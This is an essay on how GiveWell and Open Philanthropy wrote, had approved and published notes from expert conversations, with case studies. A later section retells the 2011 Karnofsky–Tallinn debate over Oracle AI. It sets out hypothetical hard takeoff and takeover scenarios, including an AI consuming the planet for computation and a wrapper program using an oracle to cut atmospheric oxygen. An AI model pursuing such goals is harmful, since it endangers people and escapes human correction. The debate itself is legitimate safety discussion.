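# Publishing Notes from Expert Conversations: The Practice at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

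## What the notes were and why GiveWell published them

A conversation note is a short public summary of the main points an expert, or someone at a charity, made when speaking with an organisation's staff. The staff write it, and the person they spoke with approves it before it goes online. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that researches where donations do the most good, began posting such notes around 2009. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell, continued the practice and extended it to subjects such as scientific research, climate engineering and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

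GiveWell wanted outsiders to be able to check what its conclusions rested on. Its 2012 blog post *Sharing notes from conversations* describes this as fairly straightforward in the early years, when most of its information came from charities' own documents and academic literature, and it could try to publish the documents it held. But readers cannot inspect a phone call. When an analyst reports what an expert said on one, they have to trust both that the expert said it and that the analyst understood it.

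GiveWell's list of the people it consulted on international aid in 2008 and 2009 has eighteen entries, including the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Peter Singer. Most entries consist of a name, a job title and a date, sometimes with a topic. Two, for the economist William Easterly and the health researcher Prabhat Jha, linked to notes, but both links stopped working when Yahoo Groups shut down.

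In its later index, GiveWell lists 26 entries from 2012 to 2020 for a single charity, Development Media International, and describes the notes in general as an overview of the major points that charity representatives and experts made. GiveWell's *A conversation with Justin Wolfers on February 26, 2014* (2014) opens with the participants and their positions, followed by a line explaining that GiveWell compiled the notes and a summary of why it had called Wolfers, an economist. GiveWell wanted to know what philanthropy could do in macroeconomics. The notes are a summary mostly in GiveWell's words, not a transcript.

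### The people and the changing names

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and wrote many of its public explanations of why it tried to be so open. In 2011 GiveWell made contact with Good Ventures, the new foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna later told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that most people had advised her and Moskovitz to focus on their passions, and that this advice had not helped them much. They chose to work with GiveWell rather than hire their own foundation staff.

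GiveWell Labs came out of this. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) described it as an arm of GiveWell's research that would consider any giving opportunity in any sector. Karnofsky expected it to take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and donors had committed at least $1 million for it to spend.

The project has since changed its name three times. In August 2014 it became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the work. The project was then only a brand, and its staff worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019, and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It had directed more than $4 billion by mid-2025, according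 to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*.

The Wolfers note bears GiveWell's name but is on Open Philanthropy's website. GiveWell's *Notes from Research Conversations* (2023) explains that the conversations from the shared project moved there after the two organisations separated. On the same page, GiveWell announced that it would publish fewer notes.

In August 2013, Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group formerly called the Singularity Institute. That month, in *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, he asked Karnofsky how readers could know whether to trust research that mixes studies, expert opinion and intuition. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, announced that he would start a research job at GiveWell on 1 June. Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*,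 lists him as joining Coefficient Giving that year. Both are right, because the Open Philanthropy Project did not yet employ anyone in its own name. He now leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance and international policy.

### Why so much came to rest on conversations

GiveWell said the main reason was that more people would talk to it. In its review of 2011, it called this "access", meaning the ability to get charity staff, foundation staff and academics to discuss the relevant issues. Access had improved significantly that year, which GiveWell attributed to the amount of money its recommendations had moved in 2010, a better reputation and network, and help from Good Ventures.

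GiveWell Labs then took on different questions. An analyst studying malaria or vaccines can often read randomised trials, but no trial shows whether a philanthropist should pay for research into cooling the planet, or who else might already be paying for it. Karnofsky told Muehlhauser that Labs was looking for causes that were important, tractable and not already crowded, and that its early work was mostly an attempt to understand the basic landscape of each one. People who work in a field know that landscape, and much of what they know has never been published.

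So the calls became a large part of the evidence. GiveWell's *Geoengineering research*, a blog post from October 2013, explains that a "shallow" investigation, the quick first look at a cause, typically involved speaking with one to three people. At one stage GiveWell considered a "super shallow" version with 10 to 12 hours of work and two expert conversations. With so little other research, readers would miss much of the evidence if they had no access to the conversations.

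Twelve days after Labs launched, Karnofsky (2011) promised in *GiveWell Labs* to publish a list of the sources the project used for ideas, along with detailed notes from particularly noteworthy conversations. He thought GiveWell had made enough of its earlier charity research public that readers generally did not have to take its views on trust, and he wanted the same for Labs. In August 2013, he told Muehlhauser that the volume of notes had "increased dramatically" because Labs was learning more from conversations and less from studies.

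Good Ventures was doing the same thing at the same time, for a slightly different reason. In its 2012 statement *Notes from Key Conversations*, it reported that it had spent several months taking notes in important conversations and posting them with permission. It had collected summaries of more than 20 conversations with charities, academics and major foundations. It wanted to help other donors, and its hypothesis was that many of them would give better if they could see honest, detailed information about what others were funding and learning. It also admitted that it had not yet explained how the notes fitted into any broader strategy, and it thanked GiveWell for showing that this degree of openness was possible.

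A donor can use the Wolfers note to learn about macroeconomic policy regardless of what GiveWell concluded from it. To check GiveWell's reasoning, though, a reader also needs a visible link between the note and a particular claim.

### From a claim to the note behind it

Karnofsky told Muehlhauser that readers should be able to tell what every statement on GiveWell's main website is based on. A guess should be worded as one ("we'd guess that"), and a statement that depends on a longer argument should link to that argument. A statement that comes from a document, a website or a conversation should have a footnote, generally with the key quotation, and GiveWell should take steps to keep the original available.

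For example, the review of climate engineering that Labs finished in October 2013, now online as Coefficient Giving's *Geoengineering Research* (2013), reports an estimate by Andrew Parker, who had compiled a list of research projects in the field with David Keith. Parker put government spending worldwide on ongoing solar geoengineering projects at roughly $20-25 million, a total that covers several years of work for many of the projects. Footnote 22 gives the source as "Parker conversation", and the list of sources has a link under the same name. A section on method gives the date of the call, 20 May 2013, and lists four other experts whose notes are public. A reader who doubts the figure can follow the link and check whether Parker put it that way. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* has a similar list of public notes, starting with a 2011 conversation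 with the Singularity Institute.

The example also falls a little short of Karnofsky's standard. The footnote has no quotation, so readers must open the note to learn what it says. Coefficient Giving offers an archived copy of every published source on the list, but not of the notes from the two conversations. If a link to those notes breaks, as the links to the Easterly and Jha notes did, readers can no longer check the source.

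Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, doubted that any reader checked the majority of what GiveWell wrote. He thought readers spot-checked instead. When a claim seems unlikely or conflicts with something they already believe, they click from the blog post to the longer page, and from there to the footnote, until the reasoning is clear. If a few such claims hold up, they extend some trust to the others.

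GiveWell could not know which claims readers would check. Before publishing most public pages, though generally not blog posts, it had a staff member who had not written the page check its statements. If readers found one sloppy page, they would have to check everything themselves or discount everything, and Karnofsky expected that most would discount everything because they were busy.

Karnofsky gave no numbers for how much trust a few checks justify, but a hypothetical example gives a rough idea. If one claim in five on a website lacks proper support, a reader who checks ten claims at random has a chance of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, about 11%, of finding nothing wrong. If the rate is one in twenty, the chance is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, about 60%. Ten clean checks are therefore decent evidence that a site isn't careless, but weak evidence that it has no errors. Readers who check the claims they find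 suspicious do better than this if those claims are in fact more likely to lack support.

The best argument for publishing notes is that spot-checks only support trust in the kinds of claims the reader was able to check. A reader who finds ten good citations to medical journals learns little about whether the analyst reports phone calls accurately. Without notes, readers could not check any claim that came from a call, and these were a growing share of the claims at Labs. Even with notes, the check is somewhat circular because GiveWell wrote both the claim and the note that supports it, but the interviewee's approval of the note resolves this.

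### Support and outreach

Karnofsky did not expect any of this to win readers over by itself. He told Muehlhauser that GiveWell's openness came in two forms. "Support" meant making the information behind its decisions available to people who looked for it. "Outreach" meant raising topics and views unprompted and inviting questions, through the blog, conference calls, events and one-to-one talks with major donors. Support was often not enough, because people felt they had no time to evaluate everything GiveWell had written and so did not engage with it. Most engagement came from outreach, and the blog was probably the most effective part of it.

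Conversation notes are almost purely support material. They sit two or three clicks below a blog post, so few people should be expected to read them. A note that only one sceptic ever opens can still do its job if the sceptic finds in it what the footnote said would be there. But someone has to open a few notes now and then, because otherwise readers are trusting the footnotes only for how they look.

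### What a note cannot settle

A reader who traces a claim to its source note and finds that the two match learns what the expert agreed to have said. This may differ from what the expert said during the conversation, because GiveWell states on its index that some notes were changed afterwards to correct errors, remove confidential information or add material. If a note contains no criticism of an organisation, the expert may have had none or may have taken it out.

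Even if the notes accurately report Parker's estimate of $20-25 million, the estimate itself could be wrong. Labs also made its own count, which came to about $11 million a year from all funders. The two figures are roughly compatible if a typical project lasts about two years. But Coefficient Giving explains that the count started from the list Parker and Keith had compiled, so it is only partly independent of Parker's estimate.

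For its climate engineering review, GiveWell tried to reach a broad and representative set of experts. The five public notes identify some of the people it reached, but not those who declined to talk or whom nobody thought to call. A specialist could probably spot a missing name, but the ordinary donor, who needs reassurance most, could not.

How GiveWell weighed what the experts said is even harder to check. Some of the experts were ambivalent about a new funder entering the field, since more attention might make risky interventions more likely or make cutting emissions seem less important. GiveWell considered this a major reason for caution and the shortage of existing funding a major reason for interest. Readers could not judge from any note whether it struck the right balance. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, commented under the GiveWell post that disagreements about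 geoengineering often come from different world views rather than different readings of the science. If he was right, more notes would have told readers more about who believed what without helping them decide whom to agree with.

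## How a note was made, from request to approval

GiveWell arrived at its method by trial and error. Its blog post of 11 October 2012 on sharing notes describes the method and the alternatives GiveWell had given up. Staff asked for permission by email before a call, and recorded the call if the other person agreed. A colleague then summarized the recording. The interviewee could correct or veto the summary, and GiveWell put the approved version online.

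### Asking before the call

In its early years, GiveWell had no fixed time for asking permission to publish. After a particularly informative conversation, an analyst would often write it up and only then suggest publishing it. This worked in 2009 with VisionSpring, a charity that trains and supplies eyeglass sellers in the developing world, but it went badly in a couple of other cases. As GiveWell paraphrased the complaints, people had spoken frankly because they did not know that GiveWell might want to publish anything, and they felt "ambushed". The right to edit the document, which everyone had, did not make up for the surprise.

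GiveWell therefore moved the request into the email that settled the time and place of the call. It standardised the wording with help from Good Ventures, which used the same text. In the email, GiveWell explained that it wanted others to learn from its work, and asked to take notes for its website "pending your review and approval". Afterwards the interviewee could ask for changes, keep parts confidential or stop publication, since GiveWell did not want to discourage anyone from speaking frankly. In the last paragraph, GiveWell also asked to record the call so that staff could concentrate on listening. The recording would be "for our internal use only".

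Because the recording was a separate question, someone could agree to the notes and refuse the recording. GiveWell reported that the complaints stopped, since people who disliked either idea could now say so in advance. However, someone who knows that notes may appear online may hold back from the start, instead of speaking freely and deleting remarks later. The veto should reduce this effect, but GiveWell gave no evidence of how much.

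### Recording, transcript or summary

Without a recording, someone who had been on the call generally had to write the notes, so GiveWell could not hand the work to a specialist. As the number of calls grew, taking, cleaning up and sending out notes became a major burden on its staff.

GiveWell considered posting the recordings themselves, which would not have required a writer. In the few cases where it raised the idea, most people seemed uncomfortable, though William Easterly was an exception. GiveWell also published audio of its own Board meetings from 2007 until the August 2020 meeting. *Update on Board meeting transparency* says it stopped because the audio added little to outsiders' understanding, removing sensitive passages took time, and GiveWell suspected that recording for publication had made the discussions slightly worse.

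A private recording avoided most of that discomfort and still let someone else write the notes. GiveWell had one staff member write them from the recordings. In March 2014, GiveWell (2014) advertised for "Conversation Notes Writers", who could work anywhere and at any time of day if they committed to at least ten hours a week.

At one point GiveWell sent interviewees full transcripts, which they disliked because there was so much to read and edit. At a typical speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 50-minute call comes to some 7,500 words, while the Wolfers note has fewer than 2,000.

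Jeff Kaufman's transcript of an August 2013 call, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), suggests what a summary can usefully cut and what it might lose. Karnofsky and four others had recorded the call and posted the audio. Near the start they settle whether to say "flow-on" or "flow-through" effects, which a summary could omit without loss. Karnofsky also mentions that he read half a biology textbook to prepare for looking at scientific research. A summary might well omit this too, although it would help a reader judge how much he knew.

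GiveWell changed the format of its notes gradually. For VisionSpring, it put a "paraphrased transcript" in the archive of its research mailing list, which follows the conversation turn by turn without keeping the exact words. GiveWell's *Notes from Call with Aravind Eye Foundation, 2/10/12* still has this form, with questions and answers under the names of the two organisations. Five months later, GiveWell's *Dr. William Easterly conversation* omits nearly all the questions and gives Easterly's answers in the first person. That format is easy to misread, because "I think people place too much weight on RCTs" (randomised trials) looks like a quotation even if a note-taker composed the sentence. By 2014 the usual form was a summary in the third person, which makes it clearer that someone else chose the words, but the reader seldom learns what the interviewer asked.

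Transcribing is much cheaper now. For a donor event in December 2024, GiveWell (2024) posted a software-generated transcript that someone had edited. But an interviewee still needs an hour to read a long transcript and decide what to take out, so the case for sending a summary is about as good as it was in 2012.

Once the interviewee had approved a note, GiveWell added it to a public index. At first the index was a list arranged by topic and organisation, and readers could subscribe to updates. GiveWell later replaced the list with a table that readers can filter by topic and sort by date.

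### The Wolfers note

The note of the Wolfers conversation is one result of this process. Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, conducted the interview. The note opens with who took part and who compiled it, followed by headed sections on subjects such as fiscal policy, advocacy, summer programmes for young economists and prediction markets. At the end, GiveWell lists existing funders and five other people to talk to, so a reader can see where the research might have gone next. The note gives the reason for the topic but not for choosing Wolfers.

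Most of the body is plain statements without "Wolfers thinks". One is that the Federal Reserve system has about a thousand economists with doctorates, while the two White House economic councils have fewer than twenty between them. Readers learn only from the line at the top that these are Wolfers's points and that GiveWell may not have checked them.

Wolfers is also blunt in the note. He doubted that the Peterson Foundation, which was spending millions of dollars a year on the budget deficit, had achieved much. He thought the Institute for New Economic Thinking had little influence because it funded people too far outside the mainstream. The note later lists the institute among the funders of macroeconomics, so an economist took some risk in approving these remarks under his own name. They are good evidence that approval does not always remove criticism, at least when the speaker is outside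 the organisations he criticises.

### What approval does to the evidence

Approval protects against the analyst mishearing or misunderstanding the expert, which is most of what a reader wants from a note. But it does not mean that anyone checked the facts, or even read every line closely. The Wolfers note, for example, abbreviates the journal *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* as both "BPEA" and "BOEA" in the same paragraph.

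The note also describes a randomised trial of mentoring for female economists. According to the note, six years later the women who took part had published on average 0.5 more papers in the *American Economic Review* than the women who did not. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) gives the trial's interim results in its abstract. After five years, the first group of participants had on average three more publications of any kind and were 25 percentage points more likely to have one in a top journal. The two accounts could both be true, since they use different measures at different times. But the note gives no source, so a reader cannot tell whether Wolfers had seen later results or was recalling the results imprecisely.

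GiveWell did not publish figures on how much interviewees changed. The closest evidence comes from health research. For *Interviewee Transcript Review* (2009), Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe sent transcripts to all 51 people they had interviewed about cancer screening policy in Canada. Of these, 22 replied and 16 made changes. They corrected 39 transcription errors, reworded 204 passages and added 43 statements. Seven people also removed a total of 39 statements, most of them opinions. Two of the seven removed comments the researchers thought particularly important or controversial.

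Three people made 33 of the 39 removals. If GiveWell's interviewees behaved at all similarly, most notes lost little or nothing and a few lost a lot, and readers cannot tell which kind they are reading. The exact numbers probably do not apply to GiveWell. Its interviewees were approving text for publication under their own names, which gave them more reason to cut, but they were reading a short summary that might already have left out the riskiest remarks.

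The note-taker has a reason to leave such remarks out. GiveWell was pleased that its note-taker had become better at writing concise notes that were likely to be approved with few changes, which saved everyone time. But a note-taker can get quick approval by omitting whatever the interviewee might strike out, and then part of the editing happens before the interviewee sees a draft.

In the Canadian study, Hagens and colleagues left the removed statements out of their analysis, as their ethics protocol required. GiveWell's email only offered to keep such statements confidential, and the analyst had still heard them. A conclusion on GiveWell's website could therefore rest partly on a remark missing from the note supporting it.

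Some journalists reject approval altogether. Three weeks before GiveWell's post, WFAE (2012), an American public radio station, reported that *The New York Times* was banning after-the-fact approval of quotations, which the Obama campaign had been demanding. The paper's executive editor, Jill Abramson, thought such approval put control over journalism "in the wrong place". Poynter, a journalism institute, quoted her memo, which told reporters to refuse if a source made approval a condition of an interview.

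A political campaign wants coverage from reporters, but an economist who spends an hour explaining fiscal policy to GiveWell is mostly doing it a favour, so letting the economist approve the notes seems fair. Abramson's objection has more force when a charity describes its own results to someone who may recommend it to donors, as in many of GiveWell's notes. The notes on AI risk, including those with the Singularity Institute and its donor Jaan Tallinn, also went through approval.

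GiveWell could have reduced the problem by marking the cuts. It promises in *Our Approach to Transparency* to indicate when it has redacted a Board document or decided not to publish one. For conversation notes, its index has only a general warning that some were changed after the conversation. A line on each note, such as "the interviewee removed one passage", would tell readers more. Some interviewees might dislike such a line because it invites questions about what they removed.

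### Two adopters

Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published conversation notes on a personal website, following the example of GiveWell and Good Ventures, and hoped that more people would do the same. Beckstead generally recorded the conversation, wrote the notes and sent them to the other participants, who could suggest changes or refuse publication. Beckstead posted notes only when enough other people seemed likely to benefit, whereas GiveWell in 2012 published notes from the vast majority of its conversations.

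Beckstead's entries usually state the purpose of the call and why he chose that person, which the Wolfers note doesn't explain. In a series on whether humans could ever settle other planets, the entries record that Anders Sandberg, a colleague in Oxford, recommended two more experts but knew of no credible critic who thought settlement impossible in principle. Beckstead wanted to hear from a sceptic, so he also interviewed the science fiction author Charles Stross, the closest Sandberg could name.

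Beckstead also disclosed gaps in the recordings. According to a short statement with one recording, of a conversation with a new fundraising charity, he cut a part about second-hand opinions of the charity. Another entry mentions that 40 minutes of audio were missing because the recorder failed. By December 2014 Beckstead was a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project. Its note *A conversation with Joan Rohlfing on December 8, 2014* has the same opening as the Wolfers note. Rohlfing was president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the conversation was part of an investigation of nuclear weapons as a global catastrophic risk.

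SoGive, a group that analyses charities for major donors, also spoke to Rohlfing, in June 2020. SoGive said that it published only the call notes likely to interest readers most, and that these were a particularly good introduction to the organisation's work. Four years later, unsure whether to publish more, it asked readers of an online forum in *Should SoGive publish more notes from calls with charities?* (Sanjay and SoGive, 2024). SoGive was meeting 10 to 30 charities a year and already taking notes, so publishing them might seem to take little extra work.

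SoGive thought this was misleading. Published documents have to meet a higher standard than internal ones, but most of the extra time would go into protecting SoGive's relationship with the charities, which had to feel able to speak openly. SoGive would have to send each charity a draft. It would also have to consider leaving out sensitive details without being asked, so that it could honestly tell readers the charity had not requested the omission.

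Beckstead, SoGive and GiveWell all let the other side see a draft. SoGive does this mainly for the reason given in GiveWell's email, which is that the notes should not make people less frank. SoGive and GiveWell also agree that cleaning up notes for outsiders takes work, but they differ on whether it is worth doing. GiveWell found the work manageable in 2012, when it relied on conversations for much of its evidence. SoGive explained that its notes mostly described what a charity does and were generally not enough to justify a donation, so publishing them would do less to explain its recommendations. SoGive was also more open about leaving things out before anyone asks.

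### Checklists

For someone writing a note:

- Ask in the email that arranges the call, and make the recording a separate question.
- Clear up anything ambiguous during the call. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* recommends this to academic interviewers, because people who review a text later may revise it into a new perspective.
- Send a short summary rather than a transcript.
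- State who wrote the note, why you chose this person, and whether either side removed anything important.
- Keep an archived copy, so that readers can still find the note if a link breaks.

For someone reading one:

- Take the date from the note itself. Coefficient Giving (2013) has a page for the Wolfers note with a date eight months before the conversation.
- Do not quote the wording as the interviewee's own. On a note from a 2013 group meeting, Coefficient Giving warns that the notes "are not direct quotations", and the same caution makes sense for the others.
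- Look up any figure you plan to use in its original source.
- Consider what the interviewee stood to gain or lose, and give more weight to criticism that survived approval than to praise.

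## What the AI-risk notes show

Readers can rarely see how a conversation note was edited, but two of the earliest notes on AI risk are exceptions. One has reviewers' comments in the margin, and the other includes emails in which the two sides discuss the wording. Later notes reveal less about how they were made, and the ones Muehlhauser produced at Open Philanthropy are mostly about consciousness.

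### The Singularity Institute interview

In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the Singularity Institute. The Institute wanted the first very capable AI to be "friendly", meaning roughly that its goals would be good for people. Karnofsky wrote up the conversation as questions from "GiveWell" and answers from "SIAI", a label covering everyone from the Institute, so readers cannot tell which answers were Murray's.

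The budget figures are the easiest part to check. The Institute put its spending at around $500,000 a year. The four salaries in the note add up to $226,000, and a fellowship programme at $15,000 a month adds $180,000. That leaves about $94,000 for everything else, which is plausible for a small organisation. The Institute estimated its income over the past year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. In a margin comment, Karnofsky added the exact gross receipts for 2009, $631,794, which Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had emailed him later. He explained that he had left the other figures unchanged because both sides had agreed to post them as rough estimates.

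Murray wrote the other four comments. In one, he corrected the description of what two researchers were working on. In another, he added that the fellowship programme would end in March and a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow in June. These comments appear beside the original text, so readers can compare the two. But Karnofsky put some of the reviewers' other corrections directly into the text without marking where.

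Karnofsky is as frank about his own views as about the Institute's. He already agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's survival, but he doubted that the Institute's team could do much about it. He saw few impressive achievements from the team, such as patents or commercial products. He thought that a team with rare insights into AI should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as translation software. The Institute replied that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous. Karnofsky also refused to support a project with an infinitesimal chance of success just because success would be worth so much, and the Institute agreed with him.

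The Institute had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky did not have to decide whether to recommend it to new donors. He said that a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the Institute, might change his mind.

### The dispute over who spoke for the Institute

Someone posting online as Louie, on the Institute's behalf, later objected that Karnofsky had not really interviewed the Institute. According to Louie, Murray was a visitor who ran a summer programme for students and would not have known what funding the Institute needed. Louie also believed that Karnofsky himself had picked Murray and had not shown the notes to anyone in charge.

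Karnofsky replied that he had emailed Michael Vassar, one of the full-time employees named in the note, to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had put him in touch with Murray. Justin Shovelain and a donor had also been present, and perhaps one or two others. Murray had reviewed the notes and asked Karnofsky to send them to Willey and Vassar, who both sent corrections. Karnofsky offered to have another conversation about funding and publish new notes. Louie thanked him and admitted that he had not known these details.

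Karnofsky was right about the procedure, but Louie had a point about the content. Muehlhauser, who had joined the Institute by then, also thought Murray's answers were out of date and had represented the Institute poorly. Although three people had reviewed the note, the Institute still didn't want readers to treat it as its own position.

The note's opening lines name Murray and Willey but not Vassar, and describe the other participants as "others of SIAI", although one was a donor. An introduction with a full list of participants, as in the Wolfers note, and a line on who arranged the meeting could have prevented much of the argument.

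### What Tallinn changed

Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a paraphrased transcript of the call, followed by the emails Karnofsky and Tallinn exchanged over the next six weeks.

Tallinn edited his answers before publication, and Karnofsky noticed that a point was missing. As Karnofsky remembered the call, Tallinn thought it very important to prevent, if possible, a "hard takeoff", a jump in AI capability that gives people no time to react. In the edited answer, Tallinn only wanted people to think about all the forms a hard takeoff might take. Karnofsky asked whether the change was deliberate and suggested adding a sentence about making sure there is time to react.

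Tallinn replied that he had rephrased the sentence to be more precise. In his new wording, hard takeoffs are dangerous because they are "one-way transitions" that people cannot correct or reverse. He offered to add that people would by definition have no time to react, in case Karnofsky found the original clearer. The published transcript has the new wording without the addition, so the phrase about time to react appears only in the emails.

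The edit was probably innocent, and Tallinn's new wording gives a good reason to worry about hard takeoffs. But it also weakened his recommendation, since thinking about all the ways something could happen is less than trying to prevent it. Tallinn explained why he changed his description of the danger, but not why he dropped the call for prevention, and Karnofsky did not ask again. In an ordinary approved note, readers would have seen only the final version.

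Even here, readers cannot see everything. Karnofsky did not include his draft of the transcript, so readers know only about the changes he raised by email. Several emails have an ellipsis where he or Tallinn cut something. The heading names Karnofsky and Tallinn as editors, but not Amodei, so readers cannot tell whether Amodei approved his remarks.

The transcript is decent evidence of Amodei's general view in 2011, but not of his exact words, which matters more now because people may want to quote him. When Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei doubted the whole comparison. He thought there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what people expected, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. He also considered the idea of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that it most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened.

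### How the Oracle AI argument developed

On the phone, Karnofsky had also asked why a powerful AI would need to act at all. If a computer could work out the consequences of different actions, it could report them instead, as an "Oracle AI". Tallinn answered that even the calculation might have harmful side effects. For example, an AI might turn the whole planet into computing material to find or test its answer. This would be especially hard to rule out if the AI could rewrite its own code.

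By email, Karnofsky pointed out that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their code, because people understood the procedure and computers could carry it out faster. He thought the same might happen with prediction. Tallinn had not considered this and replied the next day. He argued that an oracle unable to predict the effects of changing its own code would not be much more powerful than its creators, while one that could predict them might start improving itself. It might also refrain, but Tallinn thought that situation would be unstable because someone could connect the oracle to a simple program with a goal, such as one that repeatedly queries it for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

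Karnofsky compared his system to Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. He later wrote it out as a short piece of code, which works roughly like this:

1. Turn the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each prediction and keep the best one.
4. Report that action and help the user explore its consequences.

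Karnofsky asked Tallinn which step was dangerous, and Tallinn named the prediction step. Tallinn suspected that either the system was safe only because it would be worse than people at something crucial, such as programming, or it was a full oracle that seemed safe because they were imagining it doing a narrow task. Karnofsky disagreed because people can predict an action's effects without carrying it out, and he saw no reason why a computer could not do the same by applying a formula.

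By late June, Tallinn accepted that such a system was possible, but not that it made the Institute's work useless. For the work to be useless, the system would have to be the first general AI anyone built, have no side effects, and never help anyone create a more dangerous kind of AI. Tallinn understood Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident that all three conditions would hold. Tallinn himself put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%. On Tallinn's reading, Karnofsky had to be nearly certain of each condition, because a 99% chance that all three hold requires an average chance of about 99.7% for each, given that the earlier ones hold. A 10% chance requires only about 46% for each.

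Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view. He thought narrower AI would most likely make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built general AI, and he saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong. He considered the Institute's scenario to be the one that required many questionable things to be true at once.

Karnofsky conceded that it would probably be easy to turn his system into one that acts, but he expected its owners not to do so if it was unsafe. Tallinn expected competition to push them towards more powerful systems. Karnofsky concluded that they mostly disagreed about how people would behave and how to handle uncertainty, not about computer science. Tallinn did not think this conclusion mattered much, because their different probabilities already explained why they valued the Institute differently.

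Karnofsky then suggested publishing the exchange, a possibility they had discussed since May, and Tallinn agreed. The emails are long, and Karnofsky expected only motivated readers to follow them. But a typical summary would probably have given the final positions and left out the concessions, which are the best evidence that each man was listening to the other.

The conversation apparently did not change Karnofsky's mind about the Institute, despite his hopes for it in February. Eight days after the call, he still thought the Institute was working on a particularly unhelpful subset of the questions.

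### Three later notes on AI

In January 2014, Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, which was now called MIRI. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) contains a summary that Karnofsky wrote and the other two edited, and links to a 41-page transcript. MIRI says it edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity, length and privacy. Karnofsky's summary cites page numbers as high as 45, so he was probably using a different version.

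Readers can spot-check the summary because they have both documents. Karnofsky writes, for instance, that he temporarily accepted the claim that the far future matters more than anything else. *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) shows that he called the claim very questionable and accepted it for the sake of argument. The transcript also includes his jokes and descriptions of what he drew on the whiteboard.

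The notes are also a useful record of what a future funder of AI safety was thinking. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on risks such as AI and bioterrorism. Karnofsky said less than Good Ventures had. He thought work on these risks was underfunded, but wanted to look at more causes before deciding how neglected it was.

The notes from Beckstead's interview with Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, are much shorter. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) gives three conclusions on one page. Christiano was highly uncertain whether faster AI progress would increase existential risk overall. He thought a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its grants sped AI up. He favoured general improvements to the field, such as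 attracting more talented researchers.

Open Philanthropy had an obvious interest in the second conclusion, since it was investigating whether to enter the field. But the only reason in the note is that a new funder might make the field more safety-oriented. Readers learn that Christiano approved of the idea, but not how he weighed this benefit against faster progress. They could cite the note in a footnote about what he believed, but it wouldn't help them decide whether he was right.

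A year later, Karnofsky and Helen Toner interviewed two staff members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) is five pages long and far more detailed, but it often does not identify the speaker. One of its most important claims is that an AI company would need about ten years to protect its programs from expert thieves. The claim appears in a paragraph about Gillula's views on timing, but the notes don't say who made it, so it may have been either man.

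In the same paragraph, Gillula expects one to two years' warning of important technical developments. If both estimates were right, a company that waited for the warning would start about eight years too late. This conclusion is not in the note, and readers cannot tell whether the two men discussed it. Readers also learn that EFF was open to doing some AI safety work under contract, which is relevant when its staff recommend more work in the area.

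### What Muehlhauser did

Muehlhauser published conversations at MIRI, including the 2013 interview with Karnofsky on transparency, but he did not conduct these interviews at Open Philanthropy. His colleagues there interviewed Christiano and the EFF staff, and the expert notes behind the 2020 report on brain computation come from Joe Carlsmith's project.

Muehlhauser's own notes were mainly for a different project, the *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser 2017), in which he investigated which beings deserve moral concern for their own sake. He concentrated on consciousness, meaning subjective experience. His source list includes ten conversation notes from December 2015 to January 2017, each labeled "non-verbatim summary". As with the climate engineering review, the notes themselves are not among the archived copies.

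Some interviewees' backgrounds could mislead a reader looking for notes on AI risk. Gary Drescher was an AI researcher, but Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Gary Drescher, Artificial intelligence researcher, PhD, Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2016) records a conversation about which algorithms might be part of consciousness. Carl Shulman worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, but Open Philanthropy's *Carl Shulman, Research Associate, Future of Humanity Institute* (2016) appears under "Farm Animal Welfare".

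Muehlhauser's notes include objections to his own approach. He had suggested writing small computer programs to find out which features of a system people care about morally. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish, January 24, 2017* (2017), Frankish, a philosopher, doubted that the low-level details of such programs would affect people's moral intuitions much, and expected behaviour to matter more. Muehlhauser still used example programs in the report, and readers of the notes can weigh that choice against Frankish's objection.

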